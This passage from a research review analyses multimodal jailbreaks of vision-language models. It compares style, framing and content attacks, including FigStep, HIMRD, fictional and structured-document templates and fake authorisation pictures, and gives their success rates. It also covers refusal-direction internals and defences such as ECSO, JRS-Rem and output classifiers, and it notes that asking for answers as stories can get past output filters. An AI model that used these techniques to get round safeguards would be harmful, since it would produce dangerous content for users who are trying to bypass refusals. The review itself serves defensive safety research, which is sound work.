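Jia and colleagues also re-ran FigStep in their OmniSafeBench-MM benchmark. It succeeded 4.2% of the time on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but 51.3% of the time on the open model GLM-4.1V. On GPT-4o it succeeded 9.7% of the time, compared with the 48% that Gong and colleagues reported. Stricter scoring probably explains part of the difference, because Jia and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it is harmful, addresses the request and is reasonably detailed.

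### Changing the attack or changing its style

The main results of *Adversarial Style Optimization* also allow a comparison of size. This table starts from the query-relevant image attack on MM-SafetyBench. It shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, from replacing it with HIMRD, which splits a request between text and image, and from keeping it and optimising its visual style:

| Model | Original success rate | Switching to HIMRD | Optimising the style |
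|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 38.99% | +48.4 | +4.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 37.80% | +15.1 | +6.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.26% | +18.5 | +3.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 55.04% | +20.9 | +7.8 |

Switching attacks had a larger effect than style on every model, ranging from about twelve times as large on Qwen3-VL to just over twice as large on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. The gain from style may be overstated, because the styled attack had up to ten tries per request.

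The difference is greatest for requests that Qwen3-VL almost never answered. HIMRD raised success on illegal activity from 2.1% to 100%, while optimising the style left it at 2.1%. On financial advice, which the model already answered 88.0% of the time, HIMRD added 2.4 points and optimising the style added 4.8. Visual style seems to help most where refusal is already weak, while HIMRD, which splits up the request, can apparently overcome strong refusals.

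HIMRD's advantage is much less certain than it appears from these figures. In OmniSafeBench-MM, it succeeded only 7.5% of the time on a Qwen3-VL model, less often than the query-relevant attack (10.4%) or FigStep (30.9%). Poor implementation seems unlikely to be the reason, since several of HIMRD's creators also worked on that benchmark. The answers scored low for both relevance and detail, so the HarmBench judge may have accepted many replies that Jia and colleagues' criteria would reject. Human labels for a sample of HIMRD's answers are needed before anyone relies on the 48-point gap.

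The table compares replacing a whole attack with restyling one part of it, so it also doesn't show that style is weak in general. In Kumar and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o-Audio, an echo alone added 49 points on CBRN requests. A fair comparison for images would start with requests that a model refuses, then change either the style or the content, with the same number of tries for each.

### Varying several factors at once

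*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 multimodal models in a factorial experiment, which tries every combination of several factors to estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others. It combined 272 harmful aims with six prompt templates, five kinds of accompanying picture, and two ways of delivering the instruction (typed or drawn in an image). This gave 16,320 requests per model and 261,120 responses in total.

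GPT-5 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful jailbreak. Its scores agreed closely with those of human experts, and the resulting success rates differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The average success rate ranged from 2.2% on GPT-5 itself to 78.4% on GLM-4.6V.

Wang and colleagues call all six templates "prompt framing", but some are closer to style. Averaging their published rates over the 16 models gives:

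| Template | Success rate | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional story | 64.4% | Framing: adds an invented situation |
| Structured document to complete | 60.0% | Mostly style: sets the form of the answer |
| Academic analysis | 57.3% | Partly content: asks for analysis |
| Code or code comments | 37.4% | Mostly style: sets the form of the answer |
| Safety-related rationale | 31.7% | Framing: adds a reason |
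| Assigned system role | 23.0% | Framing: adds an identity |

This classification depends on the description test. Someone who asks for directions for removing a bicycle's front wheel, formatted as a document with numbered sections, is still asking how to remove the wheel. If the same question appears inside a story about a stranded cyclist, a careful description of the request would mention the story.

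The structured template had the highest success rate on the two most resistant models. It succeeded 32.1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where no other template exceeded 10.0%, and 8.8% of the time on GPT-5, where none of the others reached 2%. This resembles the FigStep result, since both attacks prompt the model to fill in a structure. However, the template may do more than set a format, and a single template can't represent every structured request.

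The experiment also did not test the requests without a template. The best template beats the worst by 41 points on average, but the results don't show how much any template adds to a direct question. Some of the weaker ones may even make models more likely to refuse.

### Is framing the largest factor?

Success rates varied more with the harmful aim than with the framing on 14 of the 16 models in Wang and colleagues' study, although they conclude that framing is the dominant source of variation. This comparison uses the measure they report for each factor, the gap between its highest and lowest success rates. On GPT-5, for example, the gap was 13.3 points between aims and 8.8 between framing templates.

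This measure is biased against framing, however, because the gap between extremes tends to grow with the number of things compared, and there are 272 aims but only six templates. Each aim's rate on a model also comes from 60 responses, compared with 2,720 for each template, so the aims' rates vary more by chance.

Grouping the aims into the benchmark's 18 categories removes most of this difference. Success rates then range from 26.7% for unlicensed medical and legal advice to 58.8% for misuse of AI agents and automation, a gap of 32 points, compared with 41 for the templates. Framing therefore looks at least as important as the broad subject of a request. Comparing how much of the total variance each factor explains would be a better test than comparing ranges.

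### Pictures that suggest permission

The accompanying pictures showed an official authorisation, an identity credential, a professional role, a work scene, or something dangerous related to the request. Wang and colleagues also ran a separate comparison with neutral pictures and no picture:

| Accompanying picture | Success rate | Change from no picture |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 47.7% | +13.0 |
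| Identity credential | 45.2% | +10.5 |
| Work scene | 44.9% | +10.1 |
| Professional role | 43.6% | +8.8 |
| Dangerous scene | 43.2% | +8.5 |
| Blank image | 37.0% | +2.2 |
| Visual noise | 35.5% | +0.8 |
| Nature scene | 35.5% | +0.7 |
| No picture | 34.8% | 0.0 |

All five relevant pictures did better than the neutral ones, so the effect comes from what they depict and not merely from attaching an image. An authorisation document changes the picture's content, and it also frames the request by supplying a reason to comply, much as typing "I run a repair shop" would before a question about a bicycle wheel.

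Most of the increase doesn't depend on the apparent authority that Wang and colleagues emphasise, since even a dangerous scene added 8.5 points. In the full benchmark, the average rates for authorisation documents and dangerous scenes were only 1.4 points apart (46.7% and 45.3%). The document was the most effective of the five pictures on eight models but the least effective on Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B, where the authorisation document had a clearer advantage over the dangerous scene (71.6% compared with 64.7%). In the layer where this activity differed most between the two pictures, the model gave less attention to the harmful words when shown the document. This fits the idea that a legitimate setting draws attention away from harm, but it is only a correlation.

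The effect of a blank image is small overall, but it also differs between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave relatively more harmful answers with no image. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a blank image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more cautious, raising its refusals of harmless questions on sensitive topics from 3% to 36%.

### Typed and drawn instructions

In the same benchmark, drawing the instruction in an image lowered the success rate from 50.7% to 40.6%. Models misread or misunderstood 4.1% of the drawn instructions and 0.4% of the typed ones, but excluding those cases still leaves a gap of 8.6 points.

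Three models account for most of the overall difference. The gap was 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and about 34 on both Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The published gaps omit direction, but the overall average is possible only if all three models answered typed instructions more often than drawn ones. The average difference across the other 13 models is then 3 points, and at least one of them answered drawn instructions more often. Moving words into an image, the defining feature of FigStep, therefore has no consistent effect.

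The two results are compatible. Gong and colleagues had already found that putting an ordinary question into an image made an attack less successful, and that the image helped only when combined with the list. Newer models may also have had more safety training on text in images. Testing each of the six templates in both typed and drawn form would show whether the structured one still benefits from an image, as FigStep's list did.

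### Statements, questions and commands

OmniSafeBench-MM classifies its requests as declarative, consultative or instructive, which are roughly statements, questions and commands. This classification could have been a good test of style, since "How do I take the front wheel off?" and "Explain how to take the front wheel off" are requests for the same information. But a statement such as "I want to take the front wheel off" may not be a request for instructions.

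The published result is unusable because the paper contradicts itself. Jia and colleagues write in the text that instructive wording produced the highest success rates, but in the caption of the accompanying chart they write that consultative wording did. They give no numbers for the three types of wording, so readers can't tell which statement is right. It is also unclear whether they wrote each request in all three forms. If they didn't, the groups could differ in subject as well as wording.

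### Different reasons for failure

Content-based attacks can succeed by removing the harmful material that would trigger refusal. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) measured Qwen3-VL-32B's refusal signal, a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The signal was strongest for harmful text and moderate for harmful images. It nearly disappeared when an attack replaced the harmful object in the picture with a harmless one, even though the instruction still concerned the harmful object.

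If the claim of stylistic inconsistency is right, a style-based attack should weaken this signal but leave the harmful object recognisable. Measuring the signal on restyled pictures that the model can still describe correctly would test this.

Gong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for FigStep. In their plots of internal representations, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped in FigStep's format. However, FigStep always uses the same typed prompt and similar-looking images, so its requests would probably cluster together whether or not the model recognised the harmful ones.

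### What a filter would have to detect

A filter against FigStep must read the words in an image and judge the request they express. Gong and colleagues found that a text-reading tool recognised 89% of the text, but Llama-2-Chat classified only 40% of the extracted requests as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool only 30%. A filter against HIMRD must also combine the text and image, because the harmful request is not apparent from either alone.

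To stop a style-based attack, a filter must recognise the same harmful content in every style. Flagging the style would be useless, since nearly all charcoal drawings are harmless. *UnsafeBench* (2024) found that some image safety classifiers trained on real photographs did worse on AI-generated images, which often depict unsafe content in artistic styles. A case study in the paper varied the strength of an oil-painting effect and confirmed that artistic style affected these classifiers. The classifiers are older than the models discussed here, but the result shows that a filter can have the same weakness to style as the model it protects.

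*Adversarial Style Optimization* concludes that models need "defenses beyond content-centric filters", which seems only half right. A filter that reliably recognised harmful content in any style would stop a restyled attack, so content filters need to get better at judging content. Framing is harder to filter because the stated reason for a request may be true. Some security researchers do have permission to test a company's systems, and a filter can't verify a document from its appearance.

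The table below summarises the differences between style, content and framing. The measured effects come from different experiments, so they don't provide a basis for ranking the three.

| | Style | Framing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How the input presents the request | The situation or reason around it | What is depicted or asked, or where the harmful material appears |
| Example | A charcoal drawing | A fictional story or an authorisation document | A request split between text and image |
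| Proposed reason for failure | Refusal doesn't extend to the new style | The request seems more legitimate | The model doesn't find the harmful material where it would trigger refusal |
| What a filter must detect | The same content in any style | Harm despite a plausible reason | The full request, across text and image |
| Measured effect | +4.0 points for optimised image style on Qwen3-VL; +49 for an echo on GPT-4o-Audio | 41 points between the best and worst of six templates, two of them mostly style; +13.0 for an authorisation document | +48.4 points for switching to HIMRD on Qwen3-VL; −10.1 for drawing instructions in an image |
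| Main doubt | Extra tries for the image attack; few requests in the audio test | No plain request for comparison with the templates | HIMRD's success varies greatly between studies |

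## Explanations and defences

At least four explanations fit some of the experiments on style, and they don't all imply the same repair.

The best-known explanation is mismatched generalisation, in which a model can understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed it for text-only models in 2023, along with a second explanation, competing objectives. Developers train a model both to be helpful and to refuse some requests, and an input can strengthen the tendency to help until it outweighs the tendency to refuse. FigStep's half-finished list may do this, since it prompts the model to fill in the blanks.

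A narrower explanation is that the model has learned to associate some styles, such as cartoons, with harmless requests, and so takes them as a sign that a request is harmless. The remaining explanation is that training a language model to take images may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

| Explanation | Styles that should weaken refusal | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Those missing from safety training | Refusals of harmful requests in those styles |
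| Competing aims | Those that invite an answer, such as a list to complete | Training to refuse despite the invitation |
| Learned link | Those common in harmless training data | Refusals of harmful requests in those styles |
| Damage from visual training | None in particular, since any picture would do | Safety training on the combined model |

Mismatched generalisation and the learned link are hard to tell apart because the same fix would address both. Testing a style that is rare in all training data would separate them, since mismatched generalisation predicts that such a style will weaken refusal and the learned link predicts no effect. Charcoal drawings are presumably rarer than cartoons, and they worked better as attacks than 1990s anime in the visual-style experiments. This slightly favours mismatched generalisation, but the lettering in the attack images may have stayed more legible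 in charcoal.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

The explanations also imply different failures inside the model. If a style works because the model has learned to associate it with harmless requests, the model should represent the restyled request as less harmful. If competing aims are the cause, the model should detect the harm and answer anyway. Mismatched generalisation is compatible with either failure, because safety training could have failed to teach the model to recognise harm in the new style or to refuse such requests.

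At least in text-only models, judging harm and refusing are separate steps. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded the internal activity of small versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at two points. At the last word of the user's request, activity mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to answer it. At the end of the fixed formatting that follows the request, just before the model starts its answer, activity mainly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

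From these recordings they calculated two vectors:

v_harm = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests (at the last word)

v_refuse = average activity on refused requests − average activity on accepted requests (at the end of the formatting)

Adding either vector to Llama 3's activity made it refuse nearly all harmless requests. To distinguish the vectors' effects, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding v_harm changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding v_refuse generally left it at "No". This is causal evidence that v_harm changes the model's judgement of a request, while v_refuse mostly changes its response.

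Zhao and colleagues then examined three kinds of jailbreak. Attack templates and character strings found by automated search weakened the refusal signal, while the harm signal stayed high in some cases. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm signal too. None of the three changes only style, and persuasion is closer to framing. Measuring both signals in matched pairs of prose requests and poems would show which one verse affects.

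### What adding a picture does

Two studies of multimodal models disagree about why pictures weaken refusal. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that adding a picture causes the model to represent a harmful request as safer. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were about 90% accurate when captions replaced the pictures and about 65% accurate with the pictures themselves. When a classifier trained on the captioned versions was given the harmful requests with pictures, it labelled about 70% of them safe.

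Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that models detect harmful requests but fail to refuse them. In LLaVA-1.5 and two other open models, harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests formed three distinct groups. Many of the harmful answers also contained a warning about danger or illegality.

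The two studies used different requests, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Zou and colleagues put the harmful part of the request in the picture and typed only a vague question about it, so a model could easily miss the harm. Wei and colleagues left the harmful request in the typed text. The base attacks in the visual-style experiments included both kinds of request, so restyling could have acted through either failure.

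To measure a picture's effect, Wei and colleagues compared the model's activity h on the same typed request with and without the picture. They let d be a vector of length 1 that points from the average refused harmful request to the average answered one. The part of the picture's effect that matters for jailbreaks is then

s = [h(picture, text) − h(text)] · d

The ratio of s to the length of the whole change in activity tended to be above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless requests. Pushing LLaVA-1.5's activity along d made it answer between 67.7% and 80.1% of the harmful requests it had refused.

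That result is strong evidence that d controls refusal, but little evidence about whether the model recognises harm. A vector calculated from refused and answered requests should switch refusal off whether or not it does. In *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), suppressing a similar refusal signal made three multimodal models answer harmless questions about pictures more often, and amplifying it made them decline more often.

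Wei and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to pictures while leaving the harmful typed request unchanged. When more of the original picture was visible, s was larger and LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers more often. This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of mismatched generalisation, in which any unfamiliar picture weakens refusal, because a noisy picture is presumably less familiar than a clean one. It also agrees with the noise control on GPT-4.1-mini, where noise made the attack less successful.

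The same method could test visual style directly. To isolate the effect of charcoal, h(text) would be replaced with h(photograph, text), and the picture would be a charcoal version of the same photograph. The harm signal could then show whether the model still detected the danger. No published study appears to have measured this.

### Whether any picture weakens refusal

If visual training damages refusal, even a blank picture might make a model answer more harmful requests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PolyJailbreak* with 400 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one. For example, they paired a request for a script that exploits software flaws with one for a script that tests software robustness. To measure how well a model's internal activity separated the two groups, they divided the distance between the groups' centres by the average distance within each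 group.

| | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, text only | 0.45 | 1.88 |
| Separation, with a blank white picture | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Attack success, text only | 37.0% | 24.3% |
| Attack success, with a blank white picture | 64.5% | 15.0% |

Wang and colleagues treat reduced separation as a cause of jailbreaks. The blank picture reduced the separation by about a quarter in LLaVA and by half in Llama. Attack success fell in Llama, contrary to their explanation. It rose sharply in LLaVA, as the explanation predicts, but this shows only a correlation.

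In a small experiment on text style, they added neutral emojis to the typed requests. This reduced the separation in both models. Attack success rose from 37.0% to 47.3% on LLaVA but fell from 24.3% to 18.0% on Llama.

Wang and colleagues also compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model it was built on, using text alone. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 45.0% of the requests and Vicuna to 36.5%, and they conclude that visual training weakened refusal. However, they list LLaVA's plain-text rate as 37.0% in the later test, which would leave almost no difference from Vicuna.

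Newer models vary even more. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank picture raised attack success on Pixtral 12B, an open model, from 48% to 81%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with a different set of 100 harmful requests, it lowered attack success from 18% to 0%. They also tested three generations of one open model family on borderline but harmless requests. The blank picture raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points in the oldest, 1 in the middle one and 28 in the newest. Visual training evidently doesn't have to weaken a model's refusals whenever it sees a picture.

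The appearance of an uninformative picture can also affect refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 more of 100 borderline harmless requests with a black picture than with a white one of the same size. It refused 34% with a blank white picture and 63% with an unrelated line drawing, although the drawing was also larger. GPT-4o mini responded almost identically to the blank white picture and the drawing, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused slightly less with the drawing. A line drawing therefore doesn't generally make models less likely to refuse.

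Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem in which models judged whether physical situations were safe. The models refused 73.1% of the time when part of a scene was marked with a red circle, compared with 41.8% when a white circle marked the same place. These results would fit a learned association between red markings and danger that makes models more cautious. Red markings presumably accompany danger more often in training data, but this explanation is an inference because the study changed the marking and not the training.

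Another result, from *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), suggests how an unrelated picture could interfere with safety. Both safe and unsafe pictures produced activity that aligned strongly with a language model's refusal signal. When the researchers estimated the activity common to ordinary pictures and subtracted it, unsafe pictures moved towards the refused requests and safe ones towards the accepted requests.

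### Which explanations have causal support

The learned-link explanation has the best causal evidence about style, but that evidence comes only from text. Training Llama-3.1-8B on harmless requests in one style weakened its refusals, especially for requests in that style. SafeStyle largely restored them with 50 refusal examples in the same style. That recovery also supports the mismatched-generalisation explanation, as does the model's poor refusal of Shakespearean requests before the training.

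The causal evidence covers only part of the competing-aims explanation. A model can fail to refuse a request even when it internally represents the request as harmful, but nobody has shown that a style causes this by strengthening the model's tendency to help. FigStep's list is consistent with the explanation, but Gong and colleagues tested the list's effect on answers, not on the internal signals for harm and refusal.

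The explanation that visual training damages a model's safety has some causal support from older open models, where removing part of a picture's effect on internal activity reduces harmful answers. This doesn't show that visual training created the weakness, and the comparison between LLaVA and Vicuna gives inconsistent results. None of the four explanations has causal evidence from pictures that differ only in style.

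### Turning pictures into words

Jia and colleagues sort defences by whether they act on the input, on the answer as the model writes it, on the finished answer, or in training. Converting a picture into words before a safety check looks especially suitable against style-based attacks. A pencil sketch and a photograph of the same bicycle should get nearly the same description, so little of the style would reach the check.

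ECSO, a defence that Gou and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses this idea. The model answers the request and checks its own answer for harm. If it finds any, it describes the picture in a caption and answers again from text alone. Zou and colleagues tested ECSO on LLaVA-1.5 with requests from MM-SafetyBench, using pictures that combined a generated image with lettering:

| Requests | Text only | With picture | With picture and ECSO |
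|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 10.2% | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Fraud | 15.2% | 64.1% | 22.2% |
| All 13 categories | 49.2% | 70.5% | 48.8% |

On average, ECSO brought attack success back to roughly the level for text, as one would expect if the language model's own refusals still work once the picture is gone. It did much better in some categories. For example, requests for malware succeeded 59.6% of the time as text alone and 19.0% with the picture and ECSO. The averages overstate the danger because they include the benchmark's milder categories and because Zou and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. Wei and colleagues used the more explicitly harmful requests and a majority vote of three judging methods, and found that ECSO lowered attack success on the same model from 81.4% to 23.1%.

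Captions lose details such as colour, texture and the arrangement of objects. For example, a caption of a bicycle may not say whether a lever or a nut holds the front wheel, which determines how to remove it. On MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about pictures, ECSO lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 30.5 to 25.4 and Qwen-VL's from 40.9 to 30.3. The questions were harmless, so these losses presumably come from false alarms that made the model discard the picture. Wei and colleagues found a smaller loss on MM-Vet but a fall from 64.0 to 57.8 on ScienceQA.

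Captions may also be less accurate for some styles. In the SAVER tests, the share of nonexistent objects in GPT-4o's descriptions was more than twice as high for cartoons as for photographs. If a caption leaves out a harmful object, ECSO still offers some protection, because the model writes its second answer from the caption rather than the picture. A system that checks the caption but answers from the picture would lack this protection.

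The published tests of ECSO don't appear to include restyled pictures or pictures designed to mislead the captioning step. An attacker could also target the model's check of its own answer, since ECSO writes a caption only when that check flags the answer as harmful.

Other input defences have different drawbacks. Image safety classifiers can share the model's weakness to style, as UnsafeBench found with artistic and AI-generated images. AdaShield adds written instructions to examine the picture and refuse unsafe requests. On LLaVA-1.5, Wei and colleagues found that it lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 81.4% to 35.3%, but also lowered the ScienceQA score from 64.0 to 39.5. Zou and colleagues found that the instructions shifted the model's activity towards "unsafe" on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which they offer as a reason for the lower score.

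JailGuard, which Jia and colleagues also include, sends altered copies of an input to the model and compares the responses. Adding a plain greyscale copy and a photographic version to these copies might expose a style-based attack, because the model could refuse one version and answer another. Each extra copy would increase the computation needed for a request, and making the photographic version would require an image editor that didn't change the content.

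### Reading or correcting internal activity

A model's own harm signal can be used to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard, a detector that uses this signal, with Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify requests. On persuasive requests that had jailbroken a model, Latent Guard detected between 41.6% and 75.0%, depending on the model, while Llama Guard 3 detected at most 17.8%. Latent Guard did much worse than Llama Guard 3 on attack templates for Qwen2, detecting 53.5% compared with 91.4%.

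Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 both raised false alarms. Among harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, Latent Guard correctly classified 78.5% to 100%, and Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 50.0% to 84.4%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who could retrain the model. After training on up to 400 harmful examples, the models began to answer harmful requests, but their harm signal hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still have caught those requests. The test didn't cover an attacker who searches for wording or pictures that lower the signal. If a style works through a learned link with harmlessness, it might lower the signal too.

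Two other defences correct the activity instead of blocking the request. ShiftDC, from Zou and colleagues, compares a request with its captioned version and removes the part of the picture's effect that makes the request seem safer. JRS-Rem, from Wei and colleagues, uses the measure s defined earlier. If the picture moves the model's activity far enough towards d, the defence replaces h with

h − s·d

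and leaves the rest of the picture's information in place. The threshold is a normalised s of 0.2, between the usual values for harmless requests and for jailbreaks.

On LLaVA-1.5, ShiftDC lowered average attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 70.5% to 43.6% and left the MM-Vet score almost unchanged. Its false alarms on harmless data rose by at most 1.6 points across four models. JRS-Rem lowered attack success on explicitly harmful HADES requests from 84.9% to 12.4%, while the MM-Vet score dropped by half a point and the ScienceQA score did not drop. When the harmful part of the request appeared only in the picture, attack success fell less, from 67.0% to 35.3%.

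Each group found that its own method performed best. In Wei and colleagues' HADES test, JRS-Rem reached 12.4% and ShiftDC reached 72.9%. An independent comparison would help in choosing between them.

JRS-Rem has the most relevant results for unfamiliar pictures. It lowered the success rate of SI-Attack, which shuffles requests and pictures, from 85.2% to 14.9% on LLaVA-1.5, even though Wei and colleagues had calculated d from unshuffled requests. They also report that attack success stayed low when an attacker had full access to the model and tailored the attack to the defence. JRS-Rem would work on charcoal drawings only if the drawings weaken refusal along d.

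Both corrections require access to a model's internal activity, so an outside company using a commercial model could not add them. JRS-Rem does not help against text-only attacks, such as verse or emotional wording, because it corrects only the changes a picture causes. The largest model in its tests had 19 billion parameters.

### Varied styles in safety training

Both mismatched generalisation and the learned link suggest adding refusals of harmful requests in many visual styles to safety training. Some results support extending this training beyond plain text questions. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* argues that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to harmful intent that a picture conveys.

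*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one such gap and its repair. When a harmful request asked a model to locate something in a picture, the model's activity was closer to that for harmless requests than when an ordinary question expressed the same intent. Further safety training moved both kinds of harmful request towards refusal, shifting the location requests more, and left harmless controls unchanged. Asking for a location changes the task as well as the style, so the result supports mismatched generalisation more than any claim about visual appearance.

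The closest test of visual styles in training found that the styles made no difference. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on threatening pictures, such as rooms full of surveillance screens and warning signs, paired with neutral questions and answers that contained no refusals or safety advice. They thought repeated exposure to such scenes would make a model more cautious in general.

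In one experiment, 12 copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B were each trained on 50 pictures in a single style. FigStep succeeded 35.6% of the time on the original model and between 11.2% and 13.7% of the time on the trained copies. The rate was 12.8% for the copy trained on photorealistic pictures and 12.6% for the one trained on abstract pictures. If the test used all 500 FigStep questions, sampling error would be about 3 points either way, so chance alone could explain the differences between styles.

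Yang and colleagues conclude that what a picture shows matters more than how it looks. Their comparison didn't include a copy of the model trained on harmless pictures, so it can't separate the effect of threatening content from that of the extra training. Which model wrote the image descriptions and answers had a much larger effect than style. FigStep's success rate fell to 12.0% with GPT-4o mini, but only to between 22.2% and 28.8% with three stronger models. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini's concise answers also taught the trained model to give short refusals.

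The test pictures are a bigger limitation for the question of style. FigStep always shows lettering on a plain background, so the experiment varied the style of the training pictures but not of the attack. A model trained on photographs could resist FigStep and still fail on a harmful watercolour. Testing the 12 trained copies on harmful pictures in each of the 12 styles would show whether a match between training and test styles matters, as it did for poems and lists.

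Tests of defences against style-based jailbreaks should also include harmless pictures in the same styles. If developers train a model to refuse only harmful charcoal drawings, it might learn to refuse charcoal drawings more often in general, including an artist's ordinary sketches. Pairing each harmful drawing with a harmless one in the same style should prevent the model from using style to predict harm.

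### Checking the answer

An output classifier reads a model's answer and blocks it if it is harmful. Jia and colleagues include ShieldLM and Llama Guard 3, which label the answer as safe or unsafe, and MLLM-Protector, which passes a harmful answer to another model to rewrite.

Classifying the model's output avoids much of the problem for attacks that restyle a picture. A model usually answers a question about a charcoal drawing in ordinary prose, so the classifier doesn't have to interpret the drawing. The same is true of spoken prompts with an echo or a frightened voice. The benefit is less certain for prompts in verse, because a model may reply to a poem with a poem. It disappears entirely when the prompt requests a particular format, because the answer is supposed to come in that format.

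Judges in jailbreak studies label answers as harmful or harmless, as output classifiers do, so their error rates roughly indicate how well such a filter would work. Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers and 100 are harmful. A filter with the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured for the HarmBench judge would block 88 of the harmful answers and 2,178 of the harmless ones. If all the answers were stories, it would block only 64 of the harmful ones.

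Ordinary traffic would probably produce far fewer false alarms, because most answers have nothing to do with harm. But even a 1% false-alarm rate would block 99 harmless answers in this example, more than the number of harmful answers caught.

Warnings inside harmful answers could cause judges to make further errors. Jailbroken models often included such warnings in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Zhou, Ye and colleagues found that token refusals misled judges in a similar way, although clearer instructions largely fixed this for GPT-4o mini. Their tests didn't include warnings written by the jailbroken model, which may be harder for judges to ignore than a fixed sentence.

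An attacker who knows about the filter could combine a restyled picture with a request for an answer written as a story. A useful test would run a restyled image attack against a model with an output classifier, once requesting ordinary answers and once requesting stories. The attacker should have the same number of tries in both cases and be able to see which answers the filter blocks. People should label a sample of the blocked and delivered answers, because if the same classifier were both filter and judge, every harmful answer it missed would be counted as safe.
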